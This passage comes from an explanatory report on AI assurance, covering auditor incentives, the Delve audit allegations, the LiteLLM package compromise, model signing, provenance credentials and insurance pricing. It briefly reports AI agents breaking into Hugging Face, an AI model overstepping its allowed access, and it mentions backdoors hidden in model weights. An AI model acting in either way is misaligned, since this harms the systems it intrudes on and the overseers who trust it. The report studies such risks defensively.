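Edelman's data cannot show what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the certifier. The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

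In the control group, the plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the treatment group, the experiment changed several things at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

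The technicians also measured pollution at control plants, which were still audited under the existing system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the legal limit, falling just below it.

The auditors must have passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%, even if every plant they reported was a real violator. A clean audit report therefore gave the regulator almost no information, since it raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44% (41/93).

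Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors. The treatment plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Those plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

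This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives can affect both what they report and how much harm follows. But the experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed, or whether a central fund would help if nobody repeated the auditors' measurements.

An AI auditor's work is harder to check, because two competent teams may attack the same model and find different faults, whereas a second technician who puts a probe in the same chimney can expect a similar reading. A dishonest AI auditor would therefore be harder to catch. This makes the Gujarat result more worrying for AI, and it means that copying the payment arrangement alone may achieve less.

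### Crash ratings and driver deaths

Crash-test ratings show that a proxy can track harm closely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, began rating cars for side crashes in 2003. In the original test, a barrier weighing about 1,500 kg and shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV hit the driver's side at 50 km/h. Dummies recorded the forces on their bodies, and the institute rated each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

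Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the ratings with about ten years of US crash records. They measured driver deaths per police-reported driver-side crash, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

| Rating | Driver's risk of death compared with a car rated poor |
|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower |
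| Acceptable | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower |

Teoh and Lund counted deaths per crash rather than per mile, so a car would not look safer just because it attracted careful drivers who crashed less often. They also included only cars with side airbags as standard, so the ratings reflected more than whether a car had them. Both researchers worked for the IIHS and had an interest in showing that its test worked, but they used official crash records, which makes a result this large hard to dismiss.

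The rating works partly because the test closely resembles the crashes that kill people. Stanovsky and colleagues' point about physics applies here, because a door that keeps its shape in the laboratory will also keep it in a similar crash on the road. The institute normally buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send in a specially prepared one. It does not wait for manufacturers to apply, and it publishes poor ratings as well as good ones. The car's structure also stays the same after the sale, whereas the vendor of a telephone agent can replace the underlying model overnight.

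Even so, manufacturers learned to design for the test. In 2016 the IIHS examined seven small SUVs that had good ratings in a crash test of the front corner on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating when the same test was run on the passenger's side. The original ratings were accurate for drivers, but families might reasonably have assumed that they applied to both front seats. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side test. In 2021 it also introduced a side-impact test with a heavier and faster barrier, because most cars were earning the top rating in the old one.

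### Delve's audit reports and LiteLLM's malware

In March 2026, customers of the AI startup Delve accused it of faking security audits, and attackers then put malware into the software of another Delve customer, the AI company LiteLLM. The two problems were separate, but they came to light within days of each other and many people treated them as one.

The audits followed the SOC 2 data-security standard. The audited company describes its own security controls, and a licensed accounting firm tests whether they exist. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. Delve sold software for preparing these audits and connected customers with auditors.

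An anonymous group of Delve customers, writing as DeepDelver (2026), analysed 494 SOC 2 reports linked from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally made public. The same awkward sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports gave the same reasons for not testing four controls: the company had suffered no security incident, lost no customers and made no significant change among its key staff. Some drafts contained an auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its systems. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote those conclusions, invented evidence such as board minutes, and used audit firms that signed without checking.

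Delve denies this. On 20 March, according to TechInformed, the company replied that it does not conduct audits and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. Its chief executive had earlier assured customers that their reports were valid and described the exposed documents as drafts. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes a later reply in which Delve called the accusations a mixture of fabricated claims, "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context. Delve also offered free repeat audits and removed audit firms that did not meet its standards.

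Templates are a reasonable explanation for identical descriptions of controls, because many small software companies need the same ones. They are a poor explanation for identical findings. Suppose that each company had a 90% chance of getting through the audit period without a significant change in key staff. The chance that all 259 would do so is

0.9^259 = 1.4 × 10^−12,

or about 1 in 700 billion. If the leaked files are genuine, someone almost certainly copied the findings. But a draft may contain placeholder text that an auditor later replaces, so the drafts alone cannot establish what the auditors checked before they signed. Their working papers could.

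A customer reading a single report would have had little chance of noticing any of this. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, runs a peer-review programme in which accountants inspect one another's firms. In May 2026 it warned reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If reviewers see warning signs, they may now compare about five audits from different partners. Audits do not meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor them to the client. The guidance does not mention Delve and is not a finding against it, but it limits how far an auditor can use templates as an excuse.

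LiteLLM makes an open-source package that lets programs call many AI models through one interface. It claimed SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification on its website (the latter is an international standard for managing information security), and Delve had handled the earlier certification work. In late March, attackers published versions of the package containing malware on PyPI, the public repository that distributes it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. The compromise exposed a token, a kind of password that let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name.

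The malware ran when someone installed an infected version of LiteLLM, then collected passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. People downloaded the infected versions more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version automatically. The attackers also infected a package from another company, Telnyx.

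A valid SOC 2 report would not have ruled out this attack. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) notes that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on the outside software it depends on, but that malware can still get in. The company being audited also proposes its own list of controls, which an auditor tests over a past period. An honest auditor could have passed LiteLLM in January and still have missed a tool that attackers compromised in March. The malware is therefore only weak evidence that the certificates were worthless, and it isn't evidence either way on whether Delve faked them.

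Some specific precautions would have helped more than a certificate. PyPI recommends that users refuse any package version less than a few days old. A three-day delay would have protected users here, since PyPI blocked the malware within three hours. Users do need an exception for urgent security fixes. PyPI also advises publishers to replace long-lasting tokens with ones that expire quickly, and LiteLLM has since done so. A buyer could ask a vendor about either precaution without understanding the rest of the vendor's security.

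Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, suffered a data breach that reports link to LiteLLM. Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that its complaint of 21 April alleges the intruders took about four terabytes of data, including recorded interviews and identity documents. Another suit over the breach also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, according to Business Insider. No court appears to have ruled on whether Delve's reports were fraudulent or whether reliance on them contributed to the breach.

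*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, published by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, reports that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April. LiteLLM moved to Vanta, a competitor, for recertification and later announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. These decisions show that the accusations damaged trust in Delve, but not that the accusations are true.

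### Underwriters Laboratories and the choice of certifier

Delve's customers could bring their own auditor or use one from Delve's network. Several plans for AI certification would give developers a similar choice. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit how they manage risk. Under most such plans, developers would choose and pay the IVO.

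Supporters argue that private assessors understand the technology better than a government agency, and that competition will encourage them to improve their standards. The government can revoke the licence of any assessor that is too lenient. Their favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests, but the mark has kept its reputation.

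Gabriel Weil, a law professor, draws the opposite lesson from UL's history in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Electricity was new, and the insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned, wanted honest advice about which equipment was dangerous. UL thus earned its authority while it answered to companies that lost money from its mistakes. Weil wants AI developers to carry compulsory liability insurance so that their insurers would have the same incentive.

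UL's later history is harder for Weil to explain, because its mark survived after manufacturers began paying UL. He replies that a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn, so they want a strict test and manufacturers have a reason to pay for one. An AI system may instead harm strangers, such as a company that a rogue model attacks, so the developer's customers have less reason to want a strict test.

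This explanation is plausible but too simple. A faulty toaster can burn down a neighbour's flat as well as the buyer's. Shops, building inspectors and courts also give manufacturers reasons to seek a credible mark, even when customers never think about it. Bad advice about blood thinners would harm the hospital's patients, but the hospital might have to compensate them and would lose their trust. It therefore has some reason to want a strict assessor, though less than a patient has.

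Weil's other precedent is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities chose which agency would rate them, so the agencies had a reason to compete by being lenient. He argues that to detect such leniency among AI assessors, a government would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them. In Gujarat, however, the regulator did not need to become an expert auditor, because technicians repeated a sample of the measurements and auditors knew that theirs might be checked. Supervising assessors can be cheaper than doing every assessment oneself, as long as somebody can repeat the test.

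The Gujarat experiment supports Weil's concern about conflicts of interest, because the people who breathed the smoke had no say in choosing the auditor. It does not show that insurance is the right remedy, because auditors in the treatment group became more truthful without any insurers involved.

Some measures would change how auditors are paid and supervised without requiring insurance. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's ban on fees that depend on the result would stop the crudest form of bias, but an IVO could still be lenient with a developer whose business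 it wants again next year.

### When marks inform

These studies do not show that a mark is worthless whenever the certified company pays for it. Websites with the Better Business Bureau's seal were somewhat better than those without it, and UL's mark has lasted more than a century. This arrangement seems most dangerous when the company also chooses the assessor, others bear the harm and nobody checks the assessor's work. All three conditions held in Gujarat before the experiment.

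A mark is more informative when vendors cannot choose whether their products are assessed. The IIHS rates cars whether or not their makers want it to, so drivers can learn that a car is poor. With TRUSTe, people could see only which sites had paid for certification and passed. An AI assessor could adopt part of the IIHS's method by buying access to every major telephone agent as an ordinary customer, asking each the same questions and publishing the failures. Vendors could not then choose which version the assessor saw, though some vendors' terms might forbid such testing, and it would not reveal how developers manage their models.

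The assessor's conclusions also have to be repeatable. Repeated measurements exposed false reports in Gujarat, and comparing hundreds of reports raised the suspicions about Delve. For an AI agent, a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the live product. That would catch fabricated results but not tests that were too easy.

Finally, someone has to count both the harm and the occasions when it could have happened. Teoh and Lund could test a crash rating because US authorities record deaths and police report crashes. Lee and colleagues had recalls but no count of how often doctors used each device, so a popular device could look worse than an equally faulty one that few doctors used. The equivalent record for telephone agents would contain the number of calls, the number of dangerous instructions and the version of the agent that gave them. Connecticut could require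 its IVOs to collect these figures from the first day of its pilot and ask developers that have not sought verification for the same figures.

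## What provenance seals show and do not show

A provenance seal is a signed record of origin, so it can show which version of a telephone agent answered a call, but not whether the agent's advice was right.

### How a digital signature works

Provenance seals use digital signatures, which web browsers and PDF readers have relied on for decades. A vendor can use a seal to show customers that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since.

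1. The vendor runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single letter gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The vendor uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the hash. It publishes the signature with the file.
3. The customer hashes the file they received and uses the vendor's public key to check that this hash matches the signature.
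4. The customer's software checks whose key it is. An issuer called a certificate authority has signed a certificate that links the key to the vendor's name, and the software keeps a list of issuers it trusts.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how the two keys fit together. Let the public key be the numbers 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the file's hash 4. The vendor raises the hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

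4^7 mod 33 = 16.

The signature is 16. The customer reverses the process with the public key:

16^3 mod 33 = 4.

This matches the hash, so the check passes. If someone had altered the file so that its hash became 5, the customer would still get 4 from the signature and would know something was wrong. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody can split with today's computers.

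Stealing a key is usually easier than breaking one. A stolen key lets attackers sign as the vendor, much as a stolen token let attackers publish malware under LiteLLM's name. The issuer can then revoke the certificate so that checking software stops accepting it.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials apply this method to photographs, videos, recordings and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, writes the standard. A credential contains statements about the file, a claim that links those statements to a signer, and the signature (C2PA, 2025). Every credential must list what the signer says was done to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and must include a hash that ties it to that file.

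A news photograph might carry several credentials. The camera signs the original, then the editing program signs the cropped version and lists the original as its parent. An image generator can list the user's prompt as an input.

A valid credential shows that nobody has changed the file or the record since it was signed, and that the signer's certificate came from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA calls such a signer "trusted" on the basis of the certificate, without assessing the signer's honesty. A photographer can stage a scene, or photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the camera will correctly record that it took the photo. The history may also have gaps, because if someone edits a file without updating its credential, a later signer can attach a new one that does not cover the missing step.

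C2PA also runs a conformance programme for cameras and software. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the programme checks that a product creates, signs and reads credentials correctly and protects them from tampering. This is narrower than certifying that a product meets a safety standard. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that in the first phase companies could declare that they met the requirements themselves, because audits would have been complex and slow to arrange.

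### Signed AI models

An AI model is a set of files, so a developer can sign it too. In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free tool for signing models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool hashes the model's files, lists the hashes and signs the list. NVIDIA says it has since made signing part of how it publishes models in its own catalogue.

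As Google (2025) describes, one team may train a large general model, another may adapt it to a particular task, and a third may build it into a product. Teams often exchange models through public repositories such as Hugging Face, where an attacker could alter the weights or hide a backdoor, a behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. A team that checks the model's signature before using it will notice any change made after signing.

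Developers who do not want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to the developer's login. Users check the signature against that identity and confirm that it appears in a public log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The tool also accepts self-signed certificates, for which no outside issuer has checked the signer's name. A valid signature from a self-signed certificate identifies only a key, so the user needs another way to find out who holds it.

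| Question | Valid Content Credential | Valid model signature |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since signing? | No | No |
| Who signed it? | Someone with a certificate from an approved issuer | The holder of a particular key or login |
| Is the content true, or the model safe? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is the signer honest? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What happened before signing? | Only what the signers recorded | Unknown without a separate record of how the developer built it |

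### A signed model with a harmful flaw

Suppose a vendor adapts a language model to answer patients' questions before a colonoscopy. One of the training documents is an outdated leaflet that tells every patient to stop taking blood thinners a week beforehand. Stopping them could be fatal for someone with a recent heart stent. Nobody notices the leaflet, and the model learns the advice.

The vendor signs the finished model and uploads it. The hospital's contractor downloads it and confirms that the hashes match, the certificate leads back to the vendor, and the signature appears in the public log. The agent then starts telling patients to stop their blood thinners. The flaw was already in the model when the vendor signed it, and the checks showed only that the model came from the vendor and had not changed since.

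The signature check would also pass if an attacker had slipped the leaflet into the training data. Google argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training system. The check would fail only if the attacker had altered the model after the vendor signed it.

The value of a signature therefore depends on how much harm comes from tampering after signing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are harmful, that 95 of these acquired their flaws in training, and that attackers altered the other five after signing. If every user checks signatures, they reject those five, and the share of sound models rises from 90% to

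900 / 995 = 90.5%.

If attackers had altered 80 of the 100 harmful models, it would rise to 900/920, or 97.8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

Signatures are more useful once somebody has found the flaw. The hospital can then check which version it ran and warn the patients who spoke to it. A signed build record would help the vendor too. Google (2023) describes one such format, SLSA, which lists everything that went into a piece of software. A similar list for the model could lead an investigator to the leaflet, but somebody would still have to read it and recognise the bad advice.

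### The economics of a credible seal

Economists have argued that provenance could matter much more as AI takes over more work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to do tasks ever more cheaply while people remain slow and expensive at checking the results. An agent is worth using for a task when c_A < w, where c_A is the cost of having the agent do it and w is the wage of a person who could do it instead. The buyer can afford to check the result only if

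c_H < B,

where c_H is the cost of a human check and B is the most the buyer will spend on checking. When the first condition holds and the second does not, buyers are tempted to use the agent unchecked.

Part of c_H is the cost of checking the process, including which model ran, which tools and data it used, and who approved the result. Signatures and tamper-evident logs make this cheaper. Catalini and colleagues write the reduced cost as c_H^crypto, and argue that a task becomes affordable to check if

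c_H^crypto < B.

They also expect buyers to pay more for an output with a credible provenance signal. Let π be 1 if the output has such a signal and 0 if it does not, and let P(π) be its price. Then

P(π = 1) > P(π = 0).

Buyers would pay this premium because the signal makes checking cheaper and reduces the losses they expect from work they cannot check. Catalini and colleagues suggest that labels such as "human-made" and "human-approved" could also earn the premium. Their argument is theoretical, not based on observed prices.

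The weak step is from a cheaper check of the process to a safer result. In their definition c_H also includes the cost of checking the output, and signatures do little to reduce that. Their own formula for the cost of an expert check is

c_H(i) = w(S_nm) × t_fb(i) / S_nm,

where i is the task, S_nm is the checker's experience, w(S_nm) is the wage that a person with that experience earns, and t_fb(i) is the time before anyone can tell whether the task went well. A patient who wrongly stops a blood thinner may not have a stroke for days. A signature on the call record does not shorten that wait or make a nurse's time cheaper.

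Suppose a hospital can spend $2 on checking each call. Reviewing the advice takes $6 of a nurse's time, and confirming which model and instructions the agent used takes $3 of an engineer's time. Signed logs cut the engineer's cost to one cent, so the total falls from $9 to $6.01, still about three times the budget. A manager who compared only the one cent with the $2 budget would wrongly conclude that the hospital could now afford to check its calls.

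Signed logs help far more when the hospital tests the agent once and reuses the result. Suppose a thorough test of one version costs $100,000 and that version will take 500,000 calls, so the test costs 20 cents per call. Having an engineer confirm by hand that each call used the tested version adds $3, for a total of $3.20. Signed logs add only 1 cent, for a total of 21 cents, which is well within the budget. However, the hospital still learns only as much about safety as the test could show.

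A price premium is also weak evidence of safety. Signing is as easy for a careless developer as for a careful one, so a signature separates genuine files from counterfeits but is little evidence of the care that went into them. The best counterargument is that a signature makes the developer easier to blame, because a vendor whose name is on a harmful model cannot easily deny having released it. The vendor may then take more care if customers or courts will hold it responsible. This requires someone to discover the harm and trace it to the model.

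### Nikon's revoked certificates

A provenance seal can fail without anyone breaking its cryptography, as Nikon's did in 2025. On 27 August the company released an update that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photos. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it using the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several images into one, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. One of the images could come from a camera without Content Credentials, and the Z6 III would still sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) notes that the service was technically still in beta.

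Nikon's Z6 III camera had put mathematically valid signatures on images that it should not have signed. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon later told registered users it would stop issuing certificates. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

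Nikon withdrew the certificates quickly and publicly, but revocation affects honest photographers along with forgers, and it may not catch every forgery. Credentials can include a time stamp from an outside authority. The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that this lets software confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the issuer has since revoked it. This check keeps the credentials on old photographs usable after a certificate expires. In a case like Nikon's, though, software that relied on this check alone would also accept a forgery time-stamped before the revocation.

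### Credentials that platforms remove or ignore

Most people see photos and videos on social media, where credentials often don't reach them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight major platforms. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the credential, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open.

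In a larger test, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). A later audit used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best at 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

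These audits measured labels, which can be missing for several reasons. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, found that some platforms read only certain kinds of record. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies use the C2PA standard. Users can also lose a credential by accident. A journalist at The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credential when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

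A missing label therefore says little about a post. Suppose that half of all posts are AI-generated, and that a platform labels a third of those and never mislabels a real one. The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-generated is

(0.5 × 2/3) / (0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5) = 40%,

compared with 50% before anyone looked for a label.

C2PA has a partial remedy for lost credentials. A developer can hide a watermark in the image and store a copy of the credential elsewhere, so that software can use the watermark to find the copy. Software can also search by fingerprint, a set of features computed from the image. This may return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review them. OpenAI now adds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its images because credentials are easily lost. These methods do not make a credential's contents more accurate.

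### EU duties to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. According to Mondaq, systems that only assist with editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the final text of the amending law from the Council of the EU (2026) gives providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December to comply.

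Businesses and public bodies that use AI have separate duties to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm William Fry. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules against most companies that built both the AI system and the general-purpose model it uses, while national authorities handle most other cases.

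The Act does not prescribe a technology. The European Commission has found no single technique that meets the legal standard, so it expects providers to combine several, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply:

- providers attach signed metadata (information stored with the file) and an invisible watermark;
- they keep existing marks when someone feeds marked content into their AI system;
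- they offer the public a free way to detect their marks;
- by 2 February 2027, they make their detection tools work together, so that a fact-checker need not try each company's tool in turn.

IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. IPTC has some stake in this conclusion because C2PA credentials use its vocabulary. The Commission has accepted the code as adequate, and companies that do not sign it must justify their own methods to regulators.

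The code may improve marking at the source, but its rule on keeping marks covers content that an AI system transforms, so it would not by itself stop a social network from removing a credential when a user posts a photo. The duty also covers only where content comes from. If the hospital were in the EU, its patients could learn that the voice on the telephone was artificial, but not whether to believe what it told them about blood thinners.

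### The standard-setters' reply

The people who write these standards can fairly reply that they never made the promise critics attack. C2PA says its credentials do not judge whether the recorded history is true and are "not a cure-all for misinformation". It expects people to use them alongside fact-checking and deepfake detection. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, includes a principle against judging provenance data "good" or "bad". Google likewise wrote in 2023 that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model.

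It is sensible for a standards body not to judge whether images are true, because doing so would require investigating millions of them and would give it power over what people believe. A narrow, reliable fact about an image's origin also helps people who do investigate. An editor has a better starting point if they know which camera took a photo and when.

Some descriptions of model signing claim more than a signature can show. OpenSSF says that its signing format lets organisations verify the "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness" of a model. A signature can support the first two but not the third, because the flawed colonoscopy model would pass the same check as a sound one. Google's 2025 announcement says that signing guarantees users can trust a model, as long as nobody has compromised the training system. This is true only if "trust" means confidence that they have the developer's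 own file, not confidence that the model is safe.

Google proposed in 2023 that model repositories should put a badge on signed models to guide users towards them. This would encourage developers to sign their models, but it might also lead a hospital's contractor to choose an untested signed model over an unsigned one with years of good results. A badge that named the signer and the date, and linked to any safety tests of that exact version, would make this mistake less likely.

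## How an insurance price for AI risk is set

An insurer bases its price on what it expects to pay, which can be a small part of the harm an AI system may do. The price still looks like a better-informed opinion of the system's safety than a certification mark or a signature on a model file, because an insurer that misjudges the system may have to pay for the harm, while a certifier or signer usually does not.

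### From possible claims to a premium

Suppose the company selling a hospital's telephone agent wants liability insurance. It chooses a policy limit of $5 million and a deductible of $100,000, the part of each loss it must pay itself. The insurer considers three kinds of loss in the coming year. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly chance | Harm | Insurer pays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
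| 5% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5% | $3 million | $2.9 million | $14,500 |
| 0.05% | $20 million | $5 million | $2,500 |

The expected payments total $27,000, while the expected harm is $40,000. The rarest loss accounts for a quarter of the expected harm but less than a tenth of the expected payments, because the policy limit caps what the insurer pays for it.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates a market for AI insurance, uses the same kind of policy. For a loss L, the insurer pays

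min(M, q × max(L − D, 0)),

where D is the deductible, M is the policy limit, and q is the share of the loss above the deductible that the insurer has agreed to pay (100% in the example).

An insurer that charged $27,000 would have nothing left for its costs. Suppose that commissions, testing and claims handling take 25% of the premium and profit takes 5%. The insurer also wants $15,000 for the uncertainty in its estimates and for the capital it must hold in case of a bad year. The premium is then

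(27,000 + 15,000) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.05) = $60,000.

The charge for uncertainty may be too small. If the true chance of a $3 million loss is 2% instead of 0.5%, expected claims are $70,500, more than the whole premium.

Competition can also change the price. If a rival offers the same cover for $45,000, the insurer may match that price to keep the customer, even though the agent is no safer. Prices can rise after heavy losses, as they did in cyber insurance after ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021.

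### Pricing without a loss history

Car insurers can estimate claims from millions of past crashes. AI insurers have few past claims, and those may concern models that nobody uses any more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a schematic formula that uses other evidence:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

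Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of failure per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry in which it is used. The accumulation factor adds a charge for failures that could affect many customers at once.

Suppose that a serious failure costs $20,000 and happens once in 500,000 calls, and that the agent takes a million calls a year. Expected losses are $40,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.5 for health care and 1.2 for accumulation, then allows for a 10% profit margin:

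40,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.2 / 0.9 = $72,000.

The three adjustments raise the price by 62%, and an insurer without a loss history has to choose them largely by judgement.

To estimate severity, an insurer can look at similar accidents that did not involve AI. For example, a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Red-team attacks also help show how bad a failure could get. To estimate the probability of failure, Trout and colleagues recommend simulating the system's ordinary work and counting its failures.

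Simulations are a weak basis for pricing rare failures. By the formula for a clean test, 5,000 calls without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, a million calls would produce 600 failures and cost $12 million. The insurer would need about 1.5 million clean calls to confirm its assumed rate of 1 in 500,000. Until then, the price depends heavily on what the insurer believed before the test.

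Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. This is crude, because two hospitals with the same revenue could fall into the same price band even if one hospital's AI agent takes 2,000 calls a year and the other's takes two million. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure use directly.

Questionnaires can cover what tests leave out, such as whether an agent acts or only recommends actions, and who may intervene. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* advised insurers to ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system's instructions. But applicants often give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form soon goes out of date.

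Benchmark scores have a smaller role. Trout and colleagues consider them useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also thinks benchmarks fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

Monitoring could replace some of the missing history. The law firm article on Mondaq describes insurers tracking error rates, changes in behaviour, and how often people override the system. An applicant without monitoring might get a lower limit, a higher deductible or no cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could supply some of the data, including whether a customer has switched off a content filter. An insurer could then notice that an AI agent set up to book appointments had started giving medical advice,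 and raise the price before anyone made a claim.

A year of monitoring provides far more evidence than a 5,000-call test, though it can still miss very rare disasters. Monitoring may also cause disputes, because the insurer may refuse a claim if the logs show that the vendor knew about a fault. This gives vendors a reason to record less.

Insurers fill the remaining gaps with expert judgement. Even advocates of AI insurance say these gaps are large. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that sophisticated risk modelling for frontier AI is missing. All three work or have worked for AIUC, which sells such modelling.

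### How Munich Re prices AI errors

The reinsurer Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI errors since 2018. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the company uses a model's past performance to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. The company has also developed methods for pricing this risk automatically in real time.

One of Munich Re's examples is a bank that wants AI to value properties before it grants mortgages. Munich Re reviews the model and then covers the bank's financial losses if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made.

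Performance cover can also depend on an agreed level of accuracy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a product from Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re that pays up to €15 million when a system misses that level.

Suppose the bank's model has overvalued 2% of properties in the past, and a policy pays if it overvalues more than 3% of the next 10,000. If the errors are independent and the true rate stays at 2%, the chance of a payout is less than one in a billion. The insurer would therefore charge almost entirely for the risk that conditions change. Seminar slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two such changes. In covariate shift, the model receives different inputs, such as farms after years of city flats. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when a fall in the market makes the same flat worth less.

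This is a sound way to price frequent, countable errors. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, low-severity events and contrasts it with policies against catastrophic loss. A telephone agent could meet a 99% accuracy target and still give a few patients fatal advice, so a low price for performance cover would be weak evidence that the agent was safe.

### The ElevenLabs policy

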